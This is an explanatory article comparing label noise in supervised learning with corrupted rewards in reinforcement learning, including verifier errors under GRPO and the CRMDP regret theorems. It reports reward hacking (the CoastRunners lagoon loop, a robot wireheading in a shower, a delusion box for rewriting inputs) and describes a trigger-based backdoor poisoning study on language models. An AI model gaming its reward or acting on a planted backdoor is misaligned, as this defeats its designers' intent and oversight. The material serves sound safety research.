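# Corrupted rewards in reinforcement learning compared with label noise in supervised learning

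## What label noise and reward corruption are

In supervised learning, a program learns from labelled examples, and wrong labels among them are called label noise. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical score called a reward, and learns to favour actions that scored well. Reward corruption is the difference between the reward it receives and the one its designer intended. In both cases the error comes from the evaluator, which is the person, program or model that issues the labels or rewards. Unlike a supervised learner, a reinforcement learner influences what the evaluator scores next.

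OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives a real example of reward corruption. Researchers trained an agent (a program that takes actions) to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. They assumed that points would reflect good racing. The agent found an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

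*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. From then on, the sensor reports the maximum reward, so the robot has a reason to stay in the shower.

In the boat game, the counter added up the hits correctly and the mistake was choosing to count hits, whereas the shower broke a sensor. Everitt and colleagues still treat the two faults as one problem, because in both the agent receives a high reward where its designer would have given a low one.

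### Learning from given examples

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) describes the supervised case with photographs of cats and dogs. Each example pairs an instance (the photograph) with a label ("cat" or "dog"). The photographs come from a fixed distribution that the learner does not know. The learner uses a sample of labelled photographs to pick a rule, typically the one that disagrees with the fewest labels in the sample. The measure of success is the rule's risk, the probability that it misclassifies a new photograph from the same distribution.

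Nothing the learner does changes that distribution. A rule that mistakes every husky for a cat will not bring in more huskies.

Labels can be wrong because of human error, ambiguous instances, faulty annotation pipelines, broken sensors, and sometimes deliberate tampering. Diochnos distinguishes a rule's disagreement rate, which is how often it disagrees with the labels in the data, from its risk, which is measured against the correct labels. From the data alone, the learner can calculate the disagreement rate but not the risk. If 5 of every 100 labels are wrong, a perfect rule has a risk of zero but a disagreement rate of 5 percent.

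### Learning from chosen actions

A reinforcement learner, or agent, starts without examples and has to generate its own. At each moment it is in some state, such as a position on the race course, and it takes an action, such as turning left. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the usual criterion, which is that a program's outputs count as actions when they change what the program will later perceive. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In a language model trained this way, the policy is the model itself.

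A policy's visit distribution describes how often the agent reaches each state while following that policy. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define it as the average of the policy's state distributions over the steps of a task. They point out that the dependence of states on the policy breaks a basic assumption of statistical learning, that examples arrive independently from one fixed source. They study imitation learning, in which an expert demonstrates the right action for each state. The problem therefore arises even when every label is correct, because the learner's small mistakes carry it into states that the expert never visited.

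When the evaluator is faulty, we also need to distinguish two rewards. The true reward is the score the designer intends, and the observed reward is the score the agent receives. The two agree on most of the boat's possible routes. In the lagoon, the observed reward is high but the true reward is very low, or exactly 0 in the conference version of the paper by Everitt and colleagues.

They measure the damage by regret, which is the total true reward the best available policy would have collected minus the true reward the agent collected. If the best policy earns a true reward of 1 at each of 100 steps and the agent earns 0 throughout, the agent's regret is 100, regardless of its observed reward. An agent can therefore increase its observed reward and its regret at the same time. In the boat example, the agent had learned the task well as measured by the observed reward, the only standard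 available to it. DeepMind (2020) explained that the points for hitting targets had changed which policy was optimal.

### The 2017 contrast

The contrast between noise and corruption goes back to a remark by Everitt and colleagues in their 2017 paper. They wrote that most reinforcement learning methods allow for a noisy reward, but they considered corruption a harder problem because the reward the agent receives may be a biased estimate of the one its designer intends.

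An estimate is unbiased when its errors cancel out on average. If a sensor's readings are unbiased, an agent can closely estimate the true value by returning to the same state many times and averaging them. Averaging doesn't help in the lagoon, where the reward is as wrong on the thousandth circuit as on the first. The paper's formal model, the corrupt reward Markov decision process (CRMDP), represents this kind of error as one that depends on the state and stays the same at every visit.

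### How language models learn from verifiers

Much of the recent evidence on faulty rewards comes from language models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models, introduced the name. The model receives a question, such as a mathematics problem, and writes an answer. An automated verifier then accepts or rejects the answer, either by comparing its final result with a reference or by running the model's program against a set of tests. The reward is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and training makes accepted kinds of answer more likely. The method is cheap and needs no human judge for each answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that many researchers have also assumed it is hard to game.

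The usual way of turning these rewards into training updates is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model writes a group of G answers (64 in that work), and the evaluator scores them all. The algorithm then gives answer i an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, and "std" is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A positive advantage makes every token of the answer more likely, and a negative one makes every token less likely. The full objective also penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself.

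Suppose a verifier checks eight answers and accepts only the two that are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If the verifier also accepts one wrong answer, all three accepted answers have an advantage of about 1.29. Training then reinforces the wrong answer as much as the right ones, and reinforces the right ones less than before.

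The effect can be larger on a hard question. If all eight answers are wrong and the verifier accepts one of them, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.65, because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies rare successes. Some variants of GRPO leave out the division, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that questions the model almost always fails then count for less, even though a rare right answer to one of them may be valuable for training. If the verifier gives all the answers in a group the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

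### Kinds of error

A verifier that accepts or rejects answers can produce a false positive, where it accepts a wrong answer, or a false negative, where it rejects a right one. For example, a checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2", and a test suite that omits some case may accept a program that fails on it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier by the share of wrong answers it accepts and the share of right answers it rejects, which need not be equal.

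These rates do not show what causes the errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls an error random if, given the true reward, it does not depend on the question or the answer. The standard model of random error flips each verdict with a fixed probability. A systematic error depends on properties of the question or the answer, such as whether a keyword appears or how close a wrong number is to the right one.

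Under random error, both error rates stay constant during training because they don't depend on what the model writes. Systematic error rates can change, since the model may learn to trigger the error or avoid it. A verifier that accepts 1 percent of wrong answers when tested may accept far more a week into training, even if its code hasn't changed. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the model can produce its trigger often enough to be reinforced for it.

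Research on label noise makes the same distinction in different terms. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) separates noise that is independent of the instance, given its true label, from noise that depends on the instance. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) divides the independent kind further. In symmetric noise, every label flips with the same probability. In class-conditional noise, the probability depends on the true class, so cats may be mislabelled more often than dogs, but every cat is equally likely to be mislabelled. Both are random errors in the sense above. Instance-dependent noise, where a blurred or unusual cat is more likely to be mislabelled than a plain one, is systematic.

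Random errors can still bias the reward, however. Suppose a verifier accepts 10 percent of wrong answers and rejects 20 percent of right ones, at random. A wrong answer then earns 0.1 on average instead of 0, and a right answer earns 0.8 instead of 1. Both averages are off, so the observed reward is statistically biased. Yet right answers still earn 0.7 more than wrong ones on every question. This margin, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, is the verifier's Youden's index, J. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the constant 0.1. Gupta and Joshi show that this leaves a learning signal scaled by J, before the division by the standard deviation. The harmful bias in the boat race, by contrast, is large in the lagoon and absent elsewhere, so it changes which behaviour looks best.

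Errors also differ in whether they repeat. A persistent error is fixed once, by chance or circumstance, and recurs at every visit to the same state or question. For example, if a typist makes random mistakes while copying an answer key, each mistake recurs whenever its question is used. Fresh errors occur independently at each visit, so they average out over repeated visits, but persistent errors do not, even if they began as pure chance. In experiments on RLVR, flipping the rewards of a whole question creates persistent errors, while flipping the verdict on each response separately creates fresh ones.

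### Two dimensions, four cases

Faulty evaluators can differ in whether their errors are random or systematic, and in whether the learner chooses the data it is scored on. Each combination has an everyday example.

| | Data given | Data chosen |
|---|---|---|
| **Random error** | A clerk labels a box of pet photographs and now and then presses the wrong key, whatever the picture. A trainee learns from the box. | A commuter tries several routes to work and times each trip with a stopwatch that sometimes misreads, on any route. |
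| **Systematic error** | The clerk takes every small, fluffy dog for a cat. The trainee learns from the same box. | The stopwatch halts inside tunnels. The tunnel route looks fastest, so the commuter takes it every day. |

The trainee with the fluffy dogs will learn something false, but the harm is limited by how many of the pets he later meets are fluffy dogs. The commuter with the halting stopwatch may take the tunnel on one trip in ten at first and end up taking it every time. With the erratic stopwatch, she would probably find the best route after enough trips.

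People who compare "noise" with "corruption" often have in mind random errors in given data on one side and systematic errors in data the learner chooses on the other. These cases differ in two ways, so if the second learner does worse, the comparison alone can't show whether the cause is the pattern of the errors, the learner's freedom to choose its data, or both together. Separating these causes requires the other two combinations, and both have been studied. Work on instance-dependent label noise covers systematic errors in given data, and experiments that randomly flip an RLVR verifier's verdicts cover random errors in chosen data.

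Models can also choose their training data to different degrees. *DeepSeekMath* compares two methods that both train a model on its own correct answers. One samples the answers once, from the initial model, and the other samples them from the current model throughout training. The two performed about equally early in training, because the current model still resembled the initial one. Fresh sampling did better later, when the model's answers had drifted further from the starting point. The experiment showed the benefits of letting a model choose its data when rewards are based on correctness, but the same drift also leads a policy towards an evaluator's mistakes.

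RLVR is a mixed case because the model writes its own answers but does not choose its questions. It cannot seek out questions with wrong entries in the answer key, and encounters them only as often as the training set presents them. But if a phrase makes the verifier accept any answer, the model can write that phrase in reply to every question.

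## How wrong labels affect a learner that does not choose its data

A supervised learner has no such phrase to write, which makes the damage from wrong labels fairly easy to calculate.

### Random flips

Suppose the labels are "cat" and "dog", and a clerk flips each one with probability p, whatever the photograph. Let R be a classifier's clean risk, measured against the correct labels, and let its noisy risk be the chance that it disagrees with the clerk's label. The classifier can disagree by being wrong while the clerk is right, which has probability R(1 − p), or by being right while the clerk is wrong, which has probability (1 − R)p. When both are wrong, they agree. So

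noisy risk = R(1 − p) + (1 − R)p = p + (1 − 2p)R

If each binary label is flipped with probability p = 0.2, a classifier with a clean risk of 5 percent has a noisy risk of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 23 percent, and one with a clean risk of 15 percent has a noisy risk of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 29 percent. The gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 6, but the better classifier still ranks first. The ranking stays the same for any pair of classifiers while p is below one half. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it the ranking reverses.

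Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, built the early theory on this identity. Their example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from luggage searches that sometimes miss a stash. With perfect searches, the official could discard any rule that fails on a single traveller. With faulty ones, even the correct rule fails on some, so Angluin and Laird proposed choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements. They proved that, for a finite set of rules that includes the correct one, this gets as close to the correct rule as desired, given enough examples and a flip rate below one half. (Finding that rule can take an impractical amount of computation.)

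The noise raises the number of examples needed. A disagreement rate measured on 100 labels is typically off by 4 or 5 points, nearly the whole 6-point gap in the example. On 10,000 labels, it is typically off by less than half a point. According to *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise*, the number of examples that suffices grows, apart from logarithmic factors, with 1/(½ − p)², where p is the fraction of wrong labels. Going from 20 percent wrong labels to 40 percent multiplies that number by nine, and going from 20 percent to 49 percent multiplies it by 900.

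The identity applies to the number of mistakes, but most training programs minimise a smoother loss that is easier to compute with, and the guarantee can then fail. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) recounts a 2008 proof by Long and Servedio that, for a common family of convex losses and a restricted set of classifiers, even symmetric random flips can produce a classifier that performs much like random guessing.

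*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) gives a correction that works for any bounded loss. If each label has a 0.2 probability of being wrong and a mistake normally has a loss of 1, the corrected loss is 4/3 when the classifier disagrees with the given label and −1/3 when it agrees. A right answer then has an average loss of 0.8 × (−1/3) + 0.2 × 4/3 = 0, and a wrong answer has an average loss of 1, the same as with clean labels. The individual losses vary more than the original ones, so the learner needs more data.

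### Unequal flip rates

The ranking of classifiers is less reliable when the clerk errs more often on one class. Suppose half the photographs show cats and half show dogs, and the clerk mislabels 40 percent of the cats but only 10 percent of the dogs. One classifier mislabels 20 percent of the cats and no dogs, for a clean risk of 10 percent. Another mislabels 8 percent of the dogs and no cats, for a clean risk of 4 percent. The first disagrees with 27 percent of the clerk's labels and the second with 28.2 percent, so the worse classifier looks better because its mistakes are on cats, which the clerk also often mislabels.

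The remedy that Natarajan and colleagues proved is to weight the disagreements. If the clerk flips cats at rate a and dogs at rate b, with a + b below 1, a disagreement with a "cat" label should count (1 + a − b)/2 and one with a "dog" label (1 − a + b)/2. The noisy risk then becomes

weighted noisy risk = constant + ½(1 − a − b) × clean risk

In the example, the weights are 0.65 and 0.35, and the two classifiers score 12.75 and 11.25 percent, which restores the right order. The factor 1 − a − b is Youden's index J for the clerk, the same quantity that scales the learning signal from a noisy verifier. The learner does not need to know a and b, because it has only one weight to set and can find it in the usual way, by trying values on held-out data. On a synthetic dataset with 40 percent of its labels corrupted, the two methods reached over 88 percent accuracy.

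### Labels that an adversary chooses

Suppose an adversary chooses which labels to change, up to a share η of them. The true rule then disagrees with at most a share η of the labels. If the learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels, that rule also disagrees with at most η of them. The two rules can therefore differ from each other on at most 2η of the examples, so the learner's risk is at most about 2η. This assumes that the true rule is among those the learner considers, that the sample is large enough to represent the distribution, and that the test photographs come from the same distribution.

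An adversary can reach this ceiling. Suppose that copies of one photograph make up a share 2η of the data, and that nothing else reveals whether it shows a cat or a dog. The adversary flips half of the photograph's labels. The learner then sees "cat" and "dog" equally often on it, whichever is true, so more data can't reveal the right label. If the learner picks one label and the other is true, its error is 2η.

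The bound depends on the adversary's powers. In the malicious model, which Valiant introduced in 1985, the adversary controls each example with probability η and may replace both the input and the label. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that a learner can guarantee an error below ε only if η is less than ε/(1 + ε), which puts the unavoidable error at η/(1 − η). For 90 percent accuracy, the adversary must control fewer than about 9 percent of the examples. This limit holds even if the learner has unlimited data and computing time. The proof assumes only that the learner must handle any distribution of examples and that the set of possible rules meets a very weak condition of variety.

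*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) considers a stronger adversary, who sees the whole sample before choosing which examples to corrupt. The bound rises to 2η, even if the adversary can change only labels.

These figures apply to learners that always give the same answer to the same photograph. Blanc (2026) calculated how much a learner gains by answering some photographs at random in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*. In the example above, guessing by coin toss is wrong half the time in either world, which halves the worst-case error.

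| What the adversary may do | Lowest guaranteed error, fixed answers | Lowest guaranteed error, random answers | With η = 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace examples that fall to it by chance (malicious) | η/(1 − η) | ½ η/(1 − η) | 11.1 and 5.6 percent |
| Pick examples from the finished sample and replace them (nasty) | 2η | 1.5η | 20 and 15 percent |
| Pick examples from the finished sample and flip their labels | 2η | η | 20 and 10 percent |

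Learners can approach all of these values with enough data but can't beat them. Blanc also shows that a learner with fixed answers can do about as well as one with random answers unless some photographs recur often.

If 10 percent of labels are flipped at random, the learner's error can shrink towards zero as data accumulates, but an adversary who chooses which 10 percent to flip can keep the error at 10 or 20 percent however much data the learner gets. The error an adversary can cause is still limited in proportion to the share of labels flipped, so flipping 1 percent of them adds at most about 2 percentage points.

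### Systematic errors without an adversary

Most systematic errors are unintentional, as when a clerk labels every small, fluffy dog a cat. The 2η ceiling holds for any pattern of wrong labels, so it covers these errors as well as deliberate ones.

The identity also holds when the clerk's error rate varies from photograph to photograph. Let p(x) be the probability that he mislabels photograph x. Misclassifying x, rather than classifying it correctly, changes a classifier's noisy risk by 1 − 2p(x) times the frequency of x. If the clerk mislabels a blurred cat 40 percent of the time, the risk rises by 0.2 times the photograph's frequency, so training still discourages the mistake, though weakly. If he always mislabels a fluffy dog, p(x) is 1 and the risk falls, so training favours the mistake and more of his labels reinforce it.

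A model flexible enough to treat fluffy dogs separately from other dogs will therefore learn the clerk's error exactly. If fluffy dogs make up 3 percent of the photographs, its risk will be 3 percent. A more rigid model may also call some other dogs cats in order to fit the fluffy ones, but if the true rule is among those it can learn and it picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels, its risk cannot exceed 6 percent. In both cases, the risk is at most twice the share of photographs that are mislabelled.

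### What neural networks do with wrong labels

The theory above describes a learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements with the labels. A large neural network can often find a rule with no disagreements, because it can memorise the labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by replacing every label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. A version of the Inception network still reached 100 percent accuracy on the training set, but it scored 9.78 percent on new photographs, about what guessing would give. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20 percent of the random labels. The networks could memorise the wrong labels because those labels stayed the same on every pass through the data.

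The result undermined existing explanations of why networks work on new data, many of which assumed that networks could not fit pure noise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the same networks have low error on both training and test data when the labels are real, so the result did not show that networks learn only noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them perfectly, and the test error rose steadily with the share randomised.

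In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept the correctly labelled examples and added randomly labelled ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they added 100 random labels for every clean one. About 11 labels in 101 were then correct, where chance would give 10, yet a convolutional network classified 91 percent of new digits correctly. With 10 random labels per clean one, a network reached 85 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. With 5 random labels per clean one, another network's top five guesses included the right class for 70 percent of ImageNet photographs.

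To reach 90 percent accuracy on MNIST, the networks needed about 2,000 clean labels when each came with 10 random ones, and 10,000 when each came with 50. Counting the random labels, the training set grew from 22,000 to 510,000 examples, or 23-fold, while the correct label's edge over chance shrank by a factor of 4.6. This growth is close to the theoretical result for two classes, where the number of examples needed grows as the inverse square of the edge (4.6 squared is about 21).

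Rolnick and colleagues also skewed the wrong labels towards particular classes, such as the digits most easily confused with the right one. Accuracy stayed high as long as the right label was at least slightly more common than any other. But these results apply only to random errors, because the wrong labels never depended on the individual image and the paper explicitly assumes that no adversary chose them.

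This tolerance also holds when the learner sees the same wrong labels on every pass through the data. *Who Said What* (2017) corrupted the MNIST labels once, before training began, so the errors stayed the same throughout. Test error was 1.01 percent with clean labels, 2.29 percent when half were wrong and 8.23 percent when 80 percent were wrong. A persistent error on one handwritten 7 matters little if the training set contains thousands of other 7s and the errors in their labels are independent.

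A network can memorise wrong labels and still learn the true pattern. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock) with up to 80 percent of the labels wrong. The networks memorised the noisy labels faster than the clean ones, and their outputs suffered, but they also contained a nearly complete solution to the arithmetic. Liu and Lu extracted the part of the network that used particular frequencies and obtained near-perfect accuracy on new sums. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) likewise describes evidence that the inner layers of networks trained on shuffled labels can generalise better than their outputs. Recovering the true pattern is hard in general, however. The frequency method relies on the known structure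 of modular arithmetic, and a method that did not use this structure helped much less.

### Rare cases, shifted tests and poisoned data

All of these guarantees concern average error on data like the training data, which can be low even when the learner fails badly on a rare case. If each label has a 20 percent chance of being flipped, the majority label among 25 examples of the same kind of case will be wrong less than once in 2,000 times. A case that appears only once has a wrong label one time in five, with no other examples to correct it. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) proves that memorised wrong labels affect rare and common instances unequally, and that the standard corrections have a substantial chance of failing on the rare ones. The effect on overall accuracy is slight, but overall accuracy is the wrong measure if the rare cases are patients with an unusual disease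 or people from a group that the data barely covers.

The bound can also fail when the test distribution changes. The model that calls fluffy dogs cats is wrong on 3 percent of ordinary photographs, but it might be wrong on nearly all photographs taken at a poodle show.

Random errors can also do harm under such a shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a misleading clue to the label, and corrupted labels with probability 0.5. Among networks that fitted the noisy training set completely, those with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy on the shifted test data, whereas with clean labels the two accuracies rose together. They propose that a network memorises wrong labels by relying on irrelevant features, which does little damage until those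 features change.

In a simpler simulated setting, Sanyal and colleagues found that enlarging a noisy training set improved accuracy on familiar data but reduced it on shifted data, because at a constant noise rate a larger set contains more wrong labels for the model to memorise. Avoiding a complete fit to the training data, for example by stopping training early, kept the two accuracies moving in the same direction. Whether adding data helps with label noise, as is usually advised, therefore depends on how closely the test data resemble the training data.

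In data poisoning, an attacker plants training examples and later chooses the inputs that test the model. A common form is the backdoor, where a model behaves normally until a trigger phrase appears. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into their training text. Each poisoned document contained a short piece of ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when trained with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

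The models learned the backdoor from a tiny share of bad data and still wrote coherent text on ordinary prompts. This is consistent with the adversarial bounds, although those concern classifiers. So few bad examples can raise average error only slightly, but the attacker doesn't need to raise it. Ordinary tests can miss the backdoor because they are unlikely to contain the trigger.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. The pretraining experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether a few hundred documents would be enough to backdoor much larger models. An attacker also has to get the trigger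 into a prompt to use such a backdoor, because the poisoned model does not choose its prompts and has not learned to make the trigger appear more often.

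## The formal model of a corrupted reward channel and its negative results

Unlike a supervised learner, a reinforcement learner can often steer itself into situations where its evaluator is wrong. Theorists first studied the extreme case of an agent that controls everything it perceives.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives such an agent a "delusion box", which represents any mechanism that lets the agent rewrite its own inputs. At each step the agent outputs an ordinary action and a short program, and the box runs the program on the environment's response. The reward is one of those inputs, so a reinforcement learner can replace every reward with 1, the maximum.

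Whether the agent uses the box depends on how sure it is that the box exists. Suppose it gives the box probability P and can expect an average reward of r per step without using it. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Not using it gives at most P × r + (1 − P), because the agent can earn no more than 1 per step if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). An agent that can earn 0.5 per step without the box will use it by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists.

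Ring and Orseau argued that two other kinds of agent would also use the box. One pursues a goal defined by its inputs, and the other tries to predict its inputs, which is easy if it writes them itself. The exception is an agent that seeks as much information as possible about the world, which would not keep using the box because inputs it writes itself contain no such information. All of these agents are idealisations with unlimited computing power, and some of the arguments are informal.

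*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) argued that much simpler systems can have the same problem. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for cleaning can make messes to clean up. The paper traced such failures to general causes. For example, a robot can check the state of an office only through imperfect perception, and a capable agent might alter the physical device that computes its reward. The paper also called for test environments in which a delusion box arises naturally, such as a physics simulation where an agent can change the light that reaches its camera.

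### The corrupt reward Markov decision process

The model that Everitt and colleagues published in 2017 covers the delusion box, the shower and the boat race. It adds one component, a corruption function, to the Markov decision process, which is the standard description of a reinforcement learning problem. A CRMDP consists of

- a finite set of states, such as the rooms of a house
- a finite set of actions
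- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action
- a finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1
- a true reward function, which gives each state the reward its designer intends
- a corruption function C, which takes a state and its true reward and returns the reward the agent observes.

In symbols,

observed reward in state s = C(s, true reward in state s)

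C returns the true reward unchanged in uncorrupted states, but in the shower it returns 1 whatever the true reward is. Suppose the robot can stand in the shower, where the true reward is 0, or bake cakes in the kitchen, where the true and observed rewards are both 0.8. Each step in the shower then adds 1 to the robot's observed reward and 0.8 to its regret.

Rewards in the model depend only on the state. This is for convenience, because a larger set of states can represent rewards that also depend on the action.

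The agent always knows which state it is in and sees the observed reward there, but it never sees the true reward. Its policy can use everything it has observed so far. At the start, it may not know where its actions lead, what the true rewards are or which of them are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues represent this ignorance by a class of environments, any one of which the agent may be facing. A policy's worst-case regret is its regret in the least favourable environment of the class:

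worst-case regret = maximum over environments of (best possible total true reward − the policy's expected total true reward)

The best possible total reward is that of a policy chosen with knowledge of the environment. The adversarial bounds for wrong labels are also worst-case, because they must hold for any true rule and any choice of which labels to change.

### Mirror-image environments

Everitt and colleagues first let the class contain every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function. They proved that any policy's worst-case regret is then at least half that of the worst policy. They call this a no-free-lunch theorem (Theorem 11), after similar results about optimisation.

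The proof pairs every environment with a mirror image. In the mirror image, the true reward of each state is 1 minus the original one. Its corruption function first reverses the true reward back and then corrupts it as before, so the observed rewards are the same in both environments. For the robot, the pair looks like this:

| | Observed reward in both | True reward, original | True reward, mirror image |
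|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Because the robot observes the same things in both environments, it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two environments add up to 1 at every step, so if it earns a total of G over t steps in the original, it earns t − G in the mirror image.

Let M be the highest total that any policy could earn in the original environment, and m the lowest. Reversing the rewards turns the worst policy into the best one, so the highest possible total in the mirror image is t − m. The robot's regret is then

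in the original: M − G

in the mirror image: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

The two regrets add up to M − m whatever the robot does, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the regret of the worst policy in the original environment. Choosing the original environment to be the one where M − m is largest proves the theorem.

In the table, M − m is 0.8 per step. A robot that always showers loses 0.8 per step in the original environment and nothing in the mirror image, and the reverse is true for a robot that always bakes. A robot that splits its time equally between the two loses 0.4 per step in either environment, and no policy has a better worst case for this pair.

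With more states, the worst-case loss per step is greater than one half. Suppose the robot can move freely among n states, which all show the same observed reward. The robot then learns nothing about the true rewards from its observations, and it must spend at most 1/n of its time in at least one state. If that state has a true reward of 1 and all the others have 0, the robot loses at least 1 − 1/n per step. A robot that picks its state at random never loses more than that. This fits the conclusion of Everitt and colleagues that, without assumptions about the corruption, no agent can outperform a random one.

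They conceded that the theorem is not surprising. If every corruption function is possible, the observed reward has no connection with the true reward, and the robot has no way to tell whether the reward from the shower or the reward from the cakes is corrupt. Supervised learning has the same limit when a clerk flips half of all labels at random. The guarantees for supervised learners all assume some restriction on the wrong labels, so a fair comparison needs a similar restriction on corrupt states.

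### Two corrupt states are enough

Everitt and colleagues restricted the corruption in two ways. First, the designers may know that certain states, perhaps a laboratory, are safe, meaning that the observed reward there is correct. Second, at most q of the other states, called risky, are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues also considered assuming that the observed reward is always close to the true reward, but the shower and lagoon examples violate that assumption.

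They then made the environment easy. The agent can get from any state to any other, so it never gets trapped, and it can stay in any state indefinitely. Good states are also common. For any δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ, so at least half of them have a true reward of ½ or more. Without this condition, the only good state might be a corrupt one with an observed reward of 0, and the agent could not tell it from the bad ones.

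The paper acknowledges that real environments rarely let an agent stay in any state it chooses. But the paper's conditions only help the agent, so proving that it fails under them is a stronger result than proving that it fails in a hard environment.

Theorem 16 in the paper is such a proof. For n risky states, it constructs a class of environments with at most two corrupt states each. In that class, an agent that maximises observed reward has a worst-case regret of 1 − 1/n per step in the long run. The lowest true reward in the construction is 1/n and the highest is 1, so no policy could do worse. (In their conference paper, Everitt and colleagues use the number of all states instead of n, which gives the same figure if no state is safe.)

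Take six risky states and let the agent move from any of them to any other in one step. The possible rewards are 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1. After trying every state, the agent has observed the rewards in the first row:

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| True reward if no state is corrupt | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
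| True reward if states 1 and 6 are corrupt | 1 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 |

Both environments belong to the class. Each has at most two corrupt states, and good states are equally common in both because the true rewards are the same six numbers in a different order.

An agent that maximises observed reward goes to state 6 and stays there. If states 1 and 6 are corrupt, it earns a true reward of 1/6 per step, while an agent that knew the true rewards would stay in state 1 and earn 1. The long-run average regret is 5/6 per step, since the few steps the agent spent exploring have a negligible effect.

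State 6 does most of the damage by attracting the agent. The false reward in state 1 adds to it by hiding the best alternative. If only state 6 were corrupt, the best alternative would be state 5, and the regret would be 4/6. (That environment would break the condition on good states, because two of the six would have a true reward of 1/6.)

With 1,000 risky states, the two corrupt ones make up 0.2 percent of the total, and the worst-case regret is 0.999 per step. By comparison, if an adversary changed 0.2 percent of the labels in a training set, the learner's risk would be at most about 0.4 percent.

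Everitt and colleagues also ran a small simulation in which an agent could move or stay put on a grid of 25 tiles, one of them corrupt. The corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One or more goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles had 0.1. The agent used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state, and moved at random 10 percent of the time.

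After a million steps, averaged over 100 runs, the agent had an observed reward of 0.92 per step and a true reward of 0.009. The true reward was still 0.009 when the grid had four goal tiles instead of one. The corrupt tile's observed reward was only 0.1 higher than a goal tile's, but this was enough to keep the agent there. A softmax version, which favors actions with higher estimates but doesn't always take the highest, had a true reward between 0.03 and 0.11.

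### An agent that treats reward as evidence

One attempt to avoid the problem is to have the agent treat its observed reward as evidence about the true reward instead of as its goal. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes a design of this kind in response to the delusion box. The agent's utility depends on its model of the environment, so it gains nothing by falsifying its inputs, but the model must be accurate. The paper plays down this requirement, arguing that an agent with a bad model would fail in simpler ways, such as by mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting itself.

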